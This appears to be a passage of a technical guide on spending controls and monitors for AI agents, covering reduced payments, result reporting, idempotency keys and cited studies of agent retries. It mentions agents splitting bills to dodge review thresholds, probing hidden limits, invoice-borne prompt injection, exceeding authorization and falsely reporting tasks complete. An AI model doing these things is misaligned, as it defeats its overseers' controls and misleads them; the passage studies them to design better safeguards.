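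For hooks, the current reference leads to much the same position unless the builder does something about it. When a hook allows a call, its stated reason goes only to a debugging log. Another field, `systemMessage`, shows a message to the user and not to the model. To reach the model, the explanation has to be in `additionalContext`, which arrives alongside the tool's result. A builder who fills in the reason and assumes that the model will read it has made a silent reduction by accident. (With a denial, the model does receive the reason.)

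The model may still be able to work out what happened from the tool's result. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook redirects a new file into a folder called "sandbox", and the result includes the new location. If a payment tool returns only "success", the model can't tell from the result that the amount was reduced.

Letta, another framework for building agents, has a similar callback. According to Letta's *Permissions*, an approval can include an edited input, and the example adds a 30-second time limit to a shell command. The guide doesn't mention telling the model about the edit. It does provide identifiers that let a company match each approval to its tool call, which helps with the log. But Letta's "unrestricted" mode allows most calls without running the callback, so a payment limit in the callback would stop working as soon as somebody switched to that mode.

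Both frameworks, then, give a builder the means to edit a call, and the builder should supply the notice.

Claude Code has one safeguard against unannounced edits in its auto mode, where a classifier reviews tool calls so that a person doesn't have to approve each one. If a hook then changes the input without making its own permission decision, Claude Code can deny the call, because the classifier reviewed a different version. In some kinds of session, Claude Code reports in the denial that a hook changed the input after the review. The model can then submit the changed version itself. The hook can still deny that call or send it to a person, but it can't edit the input again, so the version that runs is the one the classifier reviewed.

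A company could apply the same principle to human approvals. A manager who approved $600 for an invoice hasn't necessarily approved $360, since she may have expected the payment to close the account. If a control later reduces the amount, the reduced payment should go back to her for approval.

### Whether a control should modify requests at all

Designers of policy engines disagree about whether the engine should rewrite an agent's tool call. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an authorization layer that can only permit, defer or deny an action. A deferred action waits for a person or for some other change in circumstances. The layer doesn't suggest alternatives or try to infer what the agent meant.

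The set of outcomes is this small mainly to keep decisions predictable. The same action under the same policy and conditions must always get the same decision, so that an auditor can replay it and see why the system made it. Faramesh converts each request to a standard form and computes a hash of it. A permit applies only to that hash, and the tool must reject anything else. A $360 payment has a different hash from a $600 one, so the agent has to propose the smaller payment itself. Even a person's approval only changes the recorded conditions, and the system then evaluates the action again instead of authorizing it directly.

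Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, reach the opposite conclusion for robots. Their policy check can allow, modify, deny or escalate an action. In their example, a robot fetches an object from a workspace it shares with people, and the policy allows the grasp but lowers its force and speed. They include "modify" so that the agent doesn't have to plan again from scratch. After a refusal it would have to, and the new plan would probably be for the same grasp done more gently.

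A control can modify calls and still be predictable. The rule "Grant the smaller of the request and the remaining budget" always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and a log can hold the hashes of the original and modified calls. But modification makes the audit harder, because someone has to check the calculation as well as the decision. It also means the control itself can introduce a wrong amount, which can't happen if it can only permit or refuse calls.

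The case for modifying an action without having the agent plan again depends on the modified action still achieving its purpose and on replanning taking substantial time or effort. Both are often true of a robot. A slower grasp still picks up the object, and Qin and colleagues' system keeps watching the robot and can pause it if the grasp becomes unstable. A bank transfer can't be paused partway if the supplier turns out to want the full amount. Planning a payment again may take only one more tool call and a few seconds, and it lets the agent ask the supplier whether $360 would help.

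This is another reason to refuse over-limit payments unless a builder has marked the tool as divisible. Automatic reduction makes more sense for a robot.

Qin and colleagues also prove that no request in their design can reach the robot without an "allow" or "modify" decision. The proof doesn't show that each modified action is safe, because that depends on whether the code that changes the request is correct. This is another reason to check the modified request before running it.

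### What the agent may wrongly conclude

When an agent tries to pay a $600 invoice with only $360 left under its limit, a control can reduce the payment without telling the agent, reduce it and notify the agent, or refuse it and report the permitted amount. Any of these responses can leave the agent with a false belief.

| Response | What the agent receives | What it may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
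| Silent reduction | "Success" | The company has paid all $600 |
| Reduction with notice | "Paid $360 of $600. The other $240 was not approved." | The control will pay the $240 later |
| Refusal with the permitted amount | "Nothing paid. At most $360 is available this month." | The supplier will accept $360 |

After a silent reduction, the agent has good reason to think that it paid the full amount. It marks the invoice as closed and emails the supplier that the full amount is on its way. Another agent later reads the closed invoice and lists it as fully paid in a monthly report. If the first agent eventually sees a bank statement showing $360, it may mistake the difference for a bank error and try to send more.

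Not telling the agent about a change does little harm when its later work doesn't depend on that change, such as when a command would have finished long before the lowered time limit anyway. This is probably true of few payments, because somebody almost always needs to know how much the company has paid.

A notice prevents most of these problems but has to be clear. "$240 remaining" could mean the unpaid part of the invoice or the money left in the budget, and an agent that reads it the second way may spend $240 it doesn't have. The agent may also assume that the supplier has agreed to the part payment.

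A misunderstanding after a refusal usually does less harm because no money has moved. The agent may take the $360 as a recommendation and request it without contacting the supplier, so the control should still require a minimum acceptable amount with the new request. The agent may also mistake a monthly budget for a limit on each payment and plan to send $360 today and $240 tomorrow. This mistake is less likely if the refusal names the limit.

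The permitted amount can change before the agent sends a new request. Suppose the control rejects a $600 payment at 10:00 and reports that $360 is available. While the agent is asking the supplier about part payment, another agent spends $100. The supplier accepts $360, but the control rejects the first agent's request for that amount because only $260 is left. The control could hold the $360 for a few minutes, but this would block other payments that need the money. If it doesn't hold the money, the message should describe the figure as the amount available now, so that the agent doesn't promise it to anyone.

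A resubmitted request can also hide the original one. The log may show that the agent asked for and received $360, with no sign that the invoice was for $600. The control should link the new request to the refused one.

### Controlling the result as well as the action

The theory of edit automata covers the actions that a monitor lets through, but mostly leaves out the results that the program gets back. In *Modeling Runtime Enforcement with Mandatory Results Automata* (2015), Dolzhenko, Ligatti and Reddy model both. Their monitor sits between a program and the system that carries out its actions. When the program attempts an action, the monitor can pass it on, send a different one or send nothing. It must then return a result to the program before handling the program's next action, which is why they call the results mandatory.

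In the invoice case, the agent attempts to pay $600 and the monitor sends a $360 payment instead. The bank replies "success", referring to the $360 payment. If the monitor forwards that reply unchanged, the agent receives a false report that its $600 payment succeeded.

A company can prevent a reduced payment from being reported as a success with a rule that covers both the action and the result, such as "Return 'success' only if the amount paid equals the amount requested." Under this rule, a monitor that can change actions but not results can reduce a payment only if the tool's own reply shows the shortfall. Otherwise, it has to refuse the payment.

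Faramesh avoids the problem because its authorization layer never changes an action, so each result corresponds to the call the agent made. The layer therefore doesn't need to transform tool outputs, and Fatmi specifies that it doesn't.

In the Claude Agent SDK, a `PostToolUse` hook can report the change to the model. It runs after the tool and can use the `updatedToolOutput` field to replace the output before the model receives it. Both hooks receive the same call identifier, so the second one can look up the original $600. Replacing "success" is safer than adding a note to it, which would give the model two messages that seem to disagree.

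The second hook can also time out, in which case, according to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps the tool's original result and the agent carries on. The model would then receive a plain "success" after a reduced payment, unless the first hook had also supplied a note. It is most reliable for the payment tool itself to return the amounts, so that an accurate answer doesn't depend on a second piece of software.

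A hook that can correct a tool's result can also falsify it, for example by changing "paid $360" to "paid $600". The log should therefore include both the tool's original result and the version the agent received.

### A message the agent can use

After paying $360 of the $600 invoice, the tool could return this:

```json
{
  "status": "partly_paid",
  "invoice": "2041",
  "currency": "USD",
  "requested_cents": 60000,
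  "granted_cents": 36000,
  "unpaid_cents": 24000,
  "reason": "The monthly budget had $360 left.",
  "retry_allowed": false,
  "next_step": "Tell the finance manager that $240 is unpaid."
}
```

The status should never be "success", because other software may check only that field. The remainder is called `unpaid_cents` so that nobody confuses it with the remaining budget. This field is optional, but including it means the agent doesn't have to do the subtraction and risk getting it wrong. If the bank has accepted the payment but not yet completed it, "partly_approved" would be a more accurate status.

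The agent can't tell from the amounts alone whether it should try again. Here `retry_allowed` is false because the budget is empty and a second request for $240 would fail. If the budget resets on 1 June, the message could allow a retry from that date. If a person has to approve the rest, the message should name who can approve it. The control still has to block retries that aren't allowed, since the agent may ignore the field and send the $240 request anyway.

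A refusal can use the same format. The status becomes "refused", the grant is zero, and the whole $600 is unpaid. The message also needs a field for the permitted amount, and it can allow a retry:

```json
{
  "status": "refused",
  "invoice": "2041",
  "currency": "USD",
  "requested_cents": 60000,
  "granted_cents": 0,
  "unpaid_cents": 60000,
  "available_now_cents": 36000,
  "reason": "The monthly budget has $360 left.",
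  "retry_allowed": true,
  "next_step": "Ask the supplier whether part payment is acceptable."
}
```

The control should write the reason and the next step from fixed templates. If it copied invoice text into the message, a dishonest supplier could put instructions for the agent in the invoice, and they would appear to come from the company's own software.

The agent may misreport the payment even if the message is clear. The accounting software should therefore take the amount from the payment record and mark the invoice as partly paid, rather than rely on the agent's summary.

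### Whether to reveal the limit

One reason to keep the spending limit and review threshold secret from an agent is that if it knows it can spend $360, it may start asking for $360 regardless of how much it needs. Another is that if it knows a person reviews every payment above $500, it may split a larger bill or ask the supplier to send two invoices.

The limit is hard to keep secret, however. If the agent learns the granted amount, a single reduced payment reveals the limit. An agent that asks for $10,000 and receives $360 knows exactly how much was available. A control that only refuses over-limit requests reveals less each time, but the agent can still search for the limit. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024, an agent that halves the range with each request can find it in ten attempts. Unless the tool offers a free test mode, this search is expensive because some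 of the attempts would be real payments.

Hiding the limit also wastes honest agents' time. An agent that is refused without being told the limit may try $550, then $500, then $450, and each attempt looks like an effort to get around the control. If it knows that $360 is available, it can stop guessing and ask the supplier.

The monthly limit should be a sum the company can afford to lose, so it still works if the agent knows it. An attacker who takes control of the agent through a misleading web page could use knowledge of the $360 limit to request exactly that amount, but the loss can't exceed it.

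A sensible compromise is to tell the agent how much is available for its request and which limit applies. The agent doesn't need to know other teams' budgets or the company's fraud-detection thresholds. It also shouldn't pass the figure on to sellers, who might raise their prices to match. Reviewers can look for requests that cluster just below a limit. Thirty payments of $499 under a $500 review threshold would deserve a closer look, though a supplier that charges $499 a month could explain them.

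### What experiments show about refusals

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested whether refusing forbidden actions helps agents complete their tasks. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and the test checks whether the booking database ends up correct. The tools in this test don't enforce the airline's policy, so if the agent cancels a ticket against that policy, the cancellation goes through without an error.

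With gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. To catch such errors, Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short programs that check a proposed call against the policy and the current database before the call runs. The gates cover cancellation eligibility, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives a structured message explaining why, instead of the tool's result, and can try something else.

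| Test | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-mini, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeat with 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, only tasks where a gate rejected a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| gpt-5.2, 250 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repeat makes the result for gpt-4o-mini fairly convincing. The gain for gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, is less certain because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test and plausible gains range from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

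On the tasks where a gate rejected a call, about two-thirds of the runs with gates still failed. An agent can receive a correct refusal with a reason and still make another mistake or give up. The experiment compares runs with gates to runs without them, so the gain combines the effect of blocking the call with the effect of explaining the refusal.

The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it rejected a call and accounted for nearly all of the improvement, but another gate was right only 5% of the time. A builder should check a sample of each rule's refusals by hand, because a rule that sounds reasonable may mostly block legitimate work.

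The gates added little in a shopping test where the tools already enforced their own rules. A company whose bank rejects over-limit payments with a clear error may likewise gain little from checking the same limit again. The gates also let a call through if the gate crashed, which limits false refusals in an experiment but would be a poor choice for a spending limit.

None of these experiments directly compares reducing a request with refusing it. Reddy and colleagues' gates only allow or reject requests, and their most useful gate concerns cancellations, which can't be made smaller. Fatmi measured how quickly Faramesh makes decisions and whether requests can bypass it. Qin and colleagues tested their complete system in 1,000 randomized simulations, where it blocked 96.2% of unauthorized actions and recovered from 90.7% of failures, but those figures don't show whether modifying an action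 was more useful than refusing it. In the earlier refund test, the agents chose the smaller refunds themselves. The case for refusing payments by default therefore rests on what a wrong part payment can cost, not on a measured difference in results.

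## Handling the part that was not granted

After a control reduces a $600 invoice payment to $360, the company still owes $240. The agent can report the balance correctly, but somebody has to decide what to do about it. If nobody does, the agent may lose track of the invoice or request the full $600 again as soon as the budget resets.

### Five ways to deal with a remainder

| Option | When it makes sense | Who should decide |
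|---|---|---|
| Cancel it | The smaller action was enough | Whoever wanted the goods, and the supplier if the company owes the money |
| Ask a person to approve it | The rest is valuable and can't wait | Someone with authority to make an exception to the limit |
| Fund it another way | Another budget covers this kind of cost | The owner of the other budget |
| Schedule it for a later budget period | The supplier will wait, and the limit is there to spread out spending | The owner of the later budget |
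| Undo the part already done | The part is useless alone and the rest probably won't follow | Whoever would pay for undoing it |

An agent that received ten of twelve machines can drop its request for the other two, but it can't cancel a debt that way. The company still owes the $240 until it pays or the supplier agrees to reduce the bill.

Anyone reviewing the remainder should see the whole invoice ("$360 of $600 paid, $240 requested"). On its own, the $240 looks like a small bill, and a company that reviews only payments above $500 would miss it. The review threshold should therefore apply to the $600. There is weak evidence that asking the user helps agents stay within their limits. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing a task, and in 21.6% when they did not. The agents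 chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference.

The agent shouldn't choose the second budget itself. With access to five budgets that each have $360 left, it could pay an $1,800 bill that none of their owners would have approved. Paying the rest with a second card raises the same problem.

### When a limit becomes a delay

Scheduling the remainder is the easiest option to automate, but automating it can defeat the limit. Suppose an agent receives a forged invoice for $3,000, and the company allows $500 per supplier per month. The company loses nothing if the control blocks the payment, but it loses the whole $3,000 in six payments if the control pays $500 and automatically pays another $500 each month.

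The delay gives people time to notice the fraud, but each payment looks routine. Automatic payments work for a company that set the limit only to spread out its spending, but not for one that set it to cap its losses.

Scheduled remainders also use up later budgets. If agents request $2,300 a month against a $2,000 budget and the control carries the excess forward, the backlog grows by $300 a month and reaches $3,600 after a year. If old remainders are paid before new requests, that backlog uses all of the next month's budget and most of the following month's.

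It is safer for the control to save a reminder than a payment order. On 1 June, the reminder starts a new request for the $240, which goes through the usual checks. A person can approve the later payment in advance, but the approval should name the invoice, the amount and an expiry date.

### How a $600 invoice costs $860

In May, the monthly budget has $360 left, so the control grants $360 of the $600 due on invoice 2041. In June, the budget resets, and the agent finds the invoice still open and submits it again for $600. The largest single payment the company allows is $500, so a control that treats the request as new grants $500. The supplier has now received $860, $260 more than the company owed, even though both payments were within the limits.

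Two checks prevent this. Let B be the amount the company originally owed, G the total already granted toward it, and p the amount that the limits currently permit. A new grant g must satisfy both conditions:

g ≤ B − G

g ≤ p

In June, B − G is $240 and p is $500, so the control can grant at most $240.

| Request for $600 | Still unpaid | Permitted by limits | Granted | Total granted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
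| May | $600 | $360 | $360 | $360 |
| June, treated as new | Not checked | $500 | $500 | $860 |
| June, with both checks | $240 | $500 | $240 | $600 |
| June, with both checks and $100 left in the budget | $240 | $100 | $100 | $460 |

The last row shows why the control also needs the second check. The company owes $240, but owing it doesn't entitle the agent to exceed June's budget.

The figure for B should come from the accounting records, because an agent could misread the invoice or add the two requests together. The control also has to match later versions of the invoice to the original record. If the supplier sends a reminder numbered 2041-R, a control that matches only exact numbers will open a new record and pay again. A late fee should increase B only after somebody accepts the fee.

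As with the budget, G should include payments that haven't settled or whose outcome is unknown. The control should also lock the invoice record when it reserves the money, so that two agents can't each pay the last $240.

The control should also recheck the minimum acceptable amount. Suppose the supplier was willing to start work for $200 in May but will deliver only after full payment. The first payment could be reduced, but the remainder has to be paid in full, because another $100 alone gets the company nothing new. Reusing May's $200 minimum in June would therefore be a mistake.

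The same mistake can happen with computing resources. An agent that needs 12 machines and already has 10 can end up with 22 if it asks for 12 again.

### What an idempotency key can and can't prevent

Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns the same result for any repeat. If the connection drops after the control sends the $360 payment, the control can safely resend it with the same key.

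The key identifies only one payment, though, and the company needs to track the whole invoice. If the control sends the $240 remainder with May's key, Stripe returns an error because the amount differs from the earlier request. If the control uses a new key, Stripe accepts the payment, but it would also accept a mistaken $500 payment.

Keys also expire, so a key prevents a duplicate payment only if the longest delay between attempts is shorter than the key's lifetime (*The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, 2026). Stripe can delete a key after 24 hours, and if the control then uses it again, Stripe treats the request as new. The newer version of Stripe's interface has a 30-day window (*Advanced error handling*), which is still a day too short if a payment attempted on 1 May is retried on 1 June.

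Using the invoice number as the key causes a different problem. Suppose the control pays the $600 in two identical requests of $300 on the same day. Stripe treats the second as a repeat and returns the first one's success message without moving any money. The company's records show $600 paid, but the supplier has received only $300. The control should give each part its own key, such as "2041-part-2", and take the part number from the ledger.

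The system that reduces requests shouldn't leave the choice of idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request, to the agent. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email and other work. In one set of tests, every service accepted these keys, and some requests timed out but took effect later. Agents resent such a request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of the retries caused duplicates. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

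A misleading label can also make a model choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a request had timed out and that they could safely repeat it with the original key. Some prompts also showed a key that belonged to something else. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the other key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

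The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires a key for checkout changes sent through its ordinary web interface. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the version for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, doesn't require one. An agent can therefore send a valid request to complete a purchase without a key.

Li recommends that the software around the agent keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry. When a payment is reduced, the $360 and the $240 count as two intended actions, and only the ledger connects them.

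### What agents did after their code failed midway

No study here tests what agents do with the remainder when a payment or request is deliberately reduced. The closest evidence comes from programs that crashed partway through. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps that agents operate by writing Python code, in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*. A block of code might add a product to a cart, create an address and place an order. If the order fails, the product is already in the cart and the address already exists. The agent receives an error and rewrites the block.

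In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 blocks that failed after at least one call that changes data. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent's new code repeated those calls.

They then sampled 200 episodes, half from models released before 2025 and half from later ones, and replayed them. By comparing the databases before and after each failed block, they confirmed that 145 blocks had changed something before failing. They could judge the outcome of 143. In 30 of those, the agent then made a change that the task didn't allow, and the damage remained at the end of all 30 runs. After weighting the sample to match the full collection of episodes, they estimated the rate of harmful recovery at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

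| Kind of harm | Recoveries | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Duplication | 20 | Creating the same address several times |
| Destruction | 4 | Emptying a cart that the user had filled earlier |
| Wrong change | 6 | Ordering a product that the task didn't ask for |

Checking for repeated calls doesn't catch all of this. Across the 51 harmful recoveries in the sample, including some where the databases couldn't confirm the first change, a simple rule for repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of the harm.

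Trofimov and Novikov also tried two kinds of identifier. In a pilot with 17 episodes and one small model, gpt-oss-20b, the model had to label each operation, and a wrapper returned the stored result whenever the model reused a label. Harm occurred in six episodes without the wrapper, in five with it, and in seven when the wrapper also blocked attempts to bypass it. These differences are too small to mean anything. The labels failed because the model tended to invent a new one when it repeated an operation.

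The other kind of identifier comes from the content of the call, such as the product and quantity. Trofimov and Novikov didn't run agents with it, but calculated which calls it would have matched. It would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly they compared the calls. Those didn't include any of the six recoveries with wrong changes, because a wrong order is usually the first call of its kind. In 30 episodes, the identifier would also have matched calls that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied its cart after a rejected order needs to add the same product again.

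Matching payments by content is even less reliable for part payments. A $360 payment and a $240 payment toward the same invoice don't match, but two legitimate $240 payments for a monthly service do.

The 24.6% figure comes from agents that faced an ordinary programming error, without a message stating what had been done and what remained, so it does not estimate how often a reduced payment leads to harm. The shopping app accounts for 136 of the 145 confirmed cases, only nine of the 200 sampled episodes used models from 2026, and more than half of the 143 outcomes came from gpt-oss-20b. Still, the study gives a company some reason to keep its own record of a half-finished job, because these agents often started again from the beginning.

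### Checking before a retry

Before a control pays the remainder, it needs to check whether the first payment went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that handles unclear replies. After a timeout, the wrapper waits, then checks for the intended result. It stops if the result is there and resends the request with the same key if the result is missing. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper repeats it, up to a fixed number of times.

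They tested this in 300 simulated runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task the agent had to set up a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and in the other it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the key.

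A separate test on the customer task suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%. With retries added, success fell to about 72% and duplicates rose to 28%.

A control that reduces payments has to use the reduced amount when it checks for an earlier payment. The invoice check in this study compares the recorded amount with the amount in the request. If the control sent $360 but checks for the agent's original $600, it finds no matching payment and sends another $360, unless the wrapper's key prevents it. The wrapper calculates that key partly from the contents of the request and the time, so a payment of the remaining $240 in June gets a new key. The wrapper still needs the ledger to determine how much of the invoice is unpaid.

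Checking for an earlier request can fail when that request is slow. In Li's tests, six leading models almost never caused a duplicate when an action had finished and only the reply was lost (0.5% of episodes). When the first request was still in progress, they checked, found nothing and tried again, and 56% of episodes ended with a duplicate. Waiting two minutes before checking solved the problem when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait produced the correct result in only 84% of episodes.

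In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the agents' reports wouldn't have revealed the problem. The control should therefore hold the remainder while the outcome of the $360 payment is unknown. Stripe recommends retrying with the same key and details for up to 24 hours. After that, the company should find out what happened to the payment before it sends anything else.

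### Reserving first and committing last

A company can avoid some awkward remainders by preparing every part of an action before making any part final. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for groups of tool calls. After the agent makes its calls, the software running the agent closes the group so that no more can be added. Atomix waits until no earlier work can conflict with the group, then either commits the whole group or aborts it.

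In one Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the three reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole group of actions commits. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations. Cancelling them is a form of compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one.

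The company could handle its invoice similarly. If it takes $360 from one budget and $240 from another, the control should reserve both amounts before sending any transfer. If the second budget is empty, the control releases the first reservation, and no money has moved.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 retail customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1 and causing faults in 30% of tool calls. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind. Six alternatives completed between 0% and 7%, but a seventh, which saved the agent's progress and replayed it, completed 53%, a result statistically indistinguishable from that of Atomix.

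The difference was clearer for irreversible actions. In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email that should not have gone out. Atomix stopped all 500, while the replay method let 200 through. A method that relied only on compensation let 400 through, because it acts after the email has gone. Two other methods also stopped every email but needed more code for each tool. These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers mislabelled the emails, Atomix let 300 through.

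Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible actions both happen. If the company pays the invoice with two bank transfers, the first may succeed and the second may keep failing. The system can then only record the partial result and alert someone. A single $600 transfer avoids this, but someone must first approve an exception to the $500 cap.

### When undoing costs money or isn't possible

How hard it is to undo a partial action depends mostly on how far it has gone, as with reversing or refunding a card payment. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee. A bank transfer usually comes back only if the recipient agrees to return it. Nobody can recover computing time that a failed job has used, and revoking an agent's access to a folder doesn't erase what the agent has already copied.

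The control also needs an accurate record of what it is undoing. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Leymann and colleagues (2026) use a log of completed steps to guide the recovery. They report that this was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and tokens on complex problems than having a language model work it out. A log is also safer than letting the agent guess, since some agents in the AppWorld study did harm by deleting things.

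Undoing a payment may be the wrong choice even when it is possible. Suppose the company has paid $360 toward goods worth $750 to it, and the supplier will deliver once it receives the other $240. If the company cancels today, the supplier keeps $60 and returns $300, but after today it returns nothing. Let q be the probability that somebody approves the $240 in time for delivery. Paying it would gain the company $510 ($750 minus $240), so waiting is worth $510q on average and cancelling is worth $300. Waiting is better only if q is above about 59%.

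The $360 doesn't appear in this comparison because the company has already paid it. The control doesn't have q or the $750 figure, so the person who ordered the goods should make the choice, and needs to hear about it before the refund deadline.
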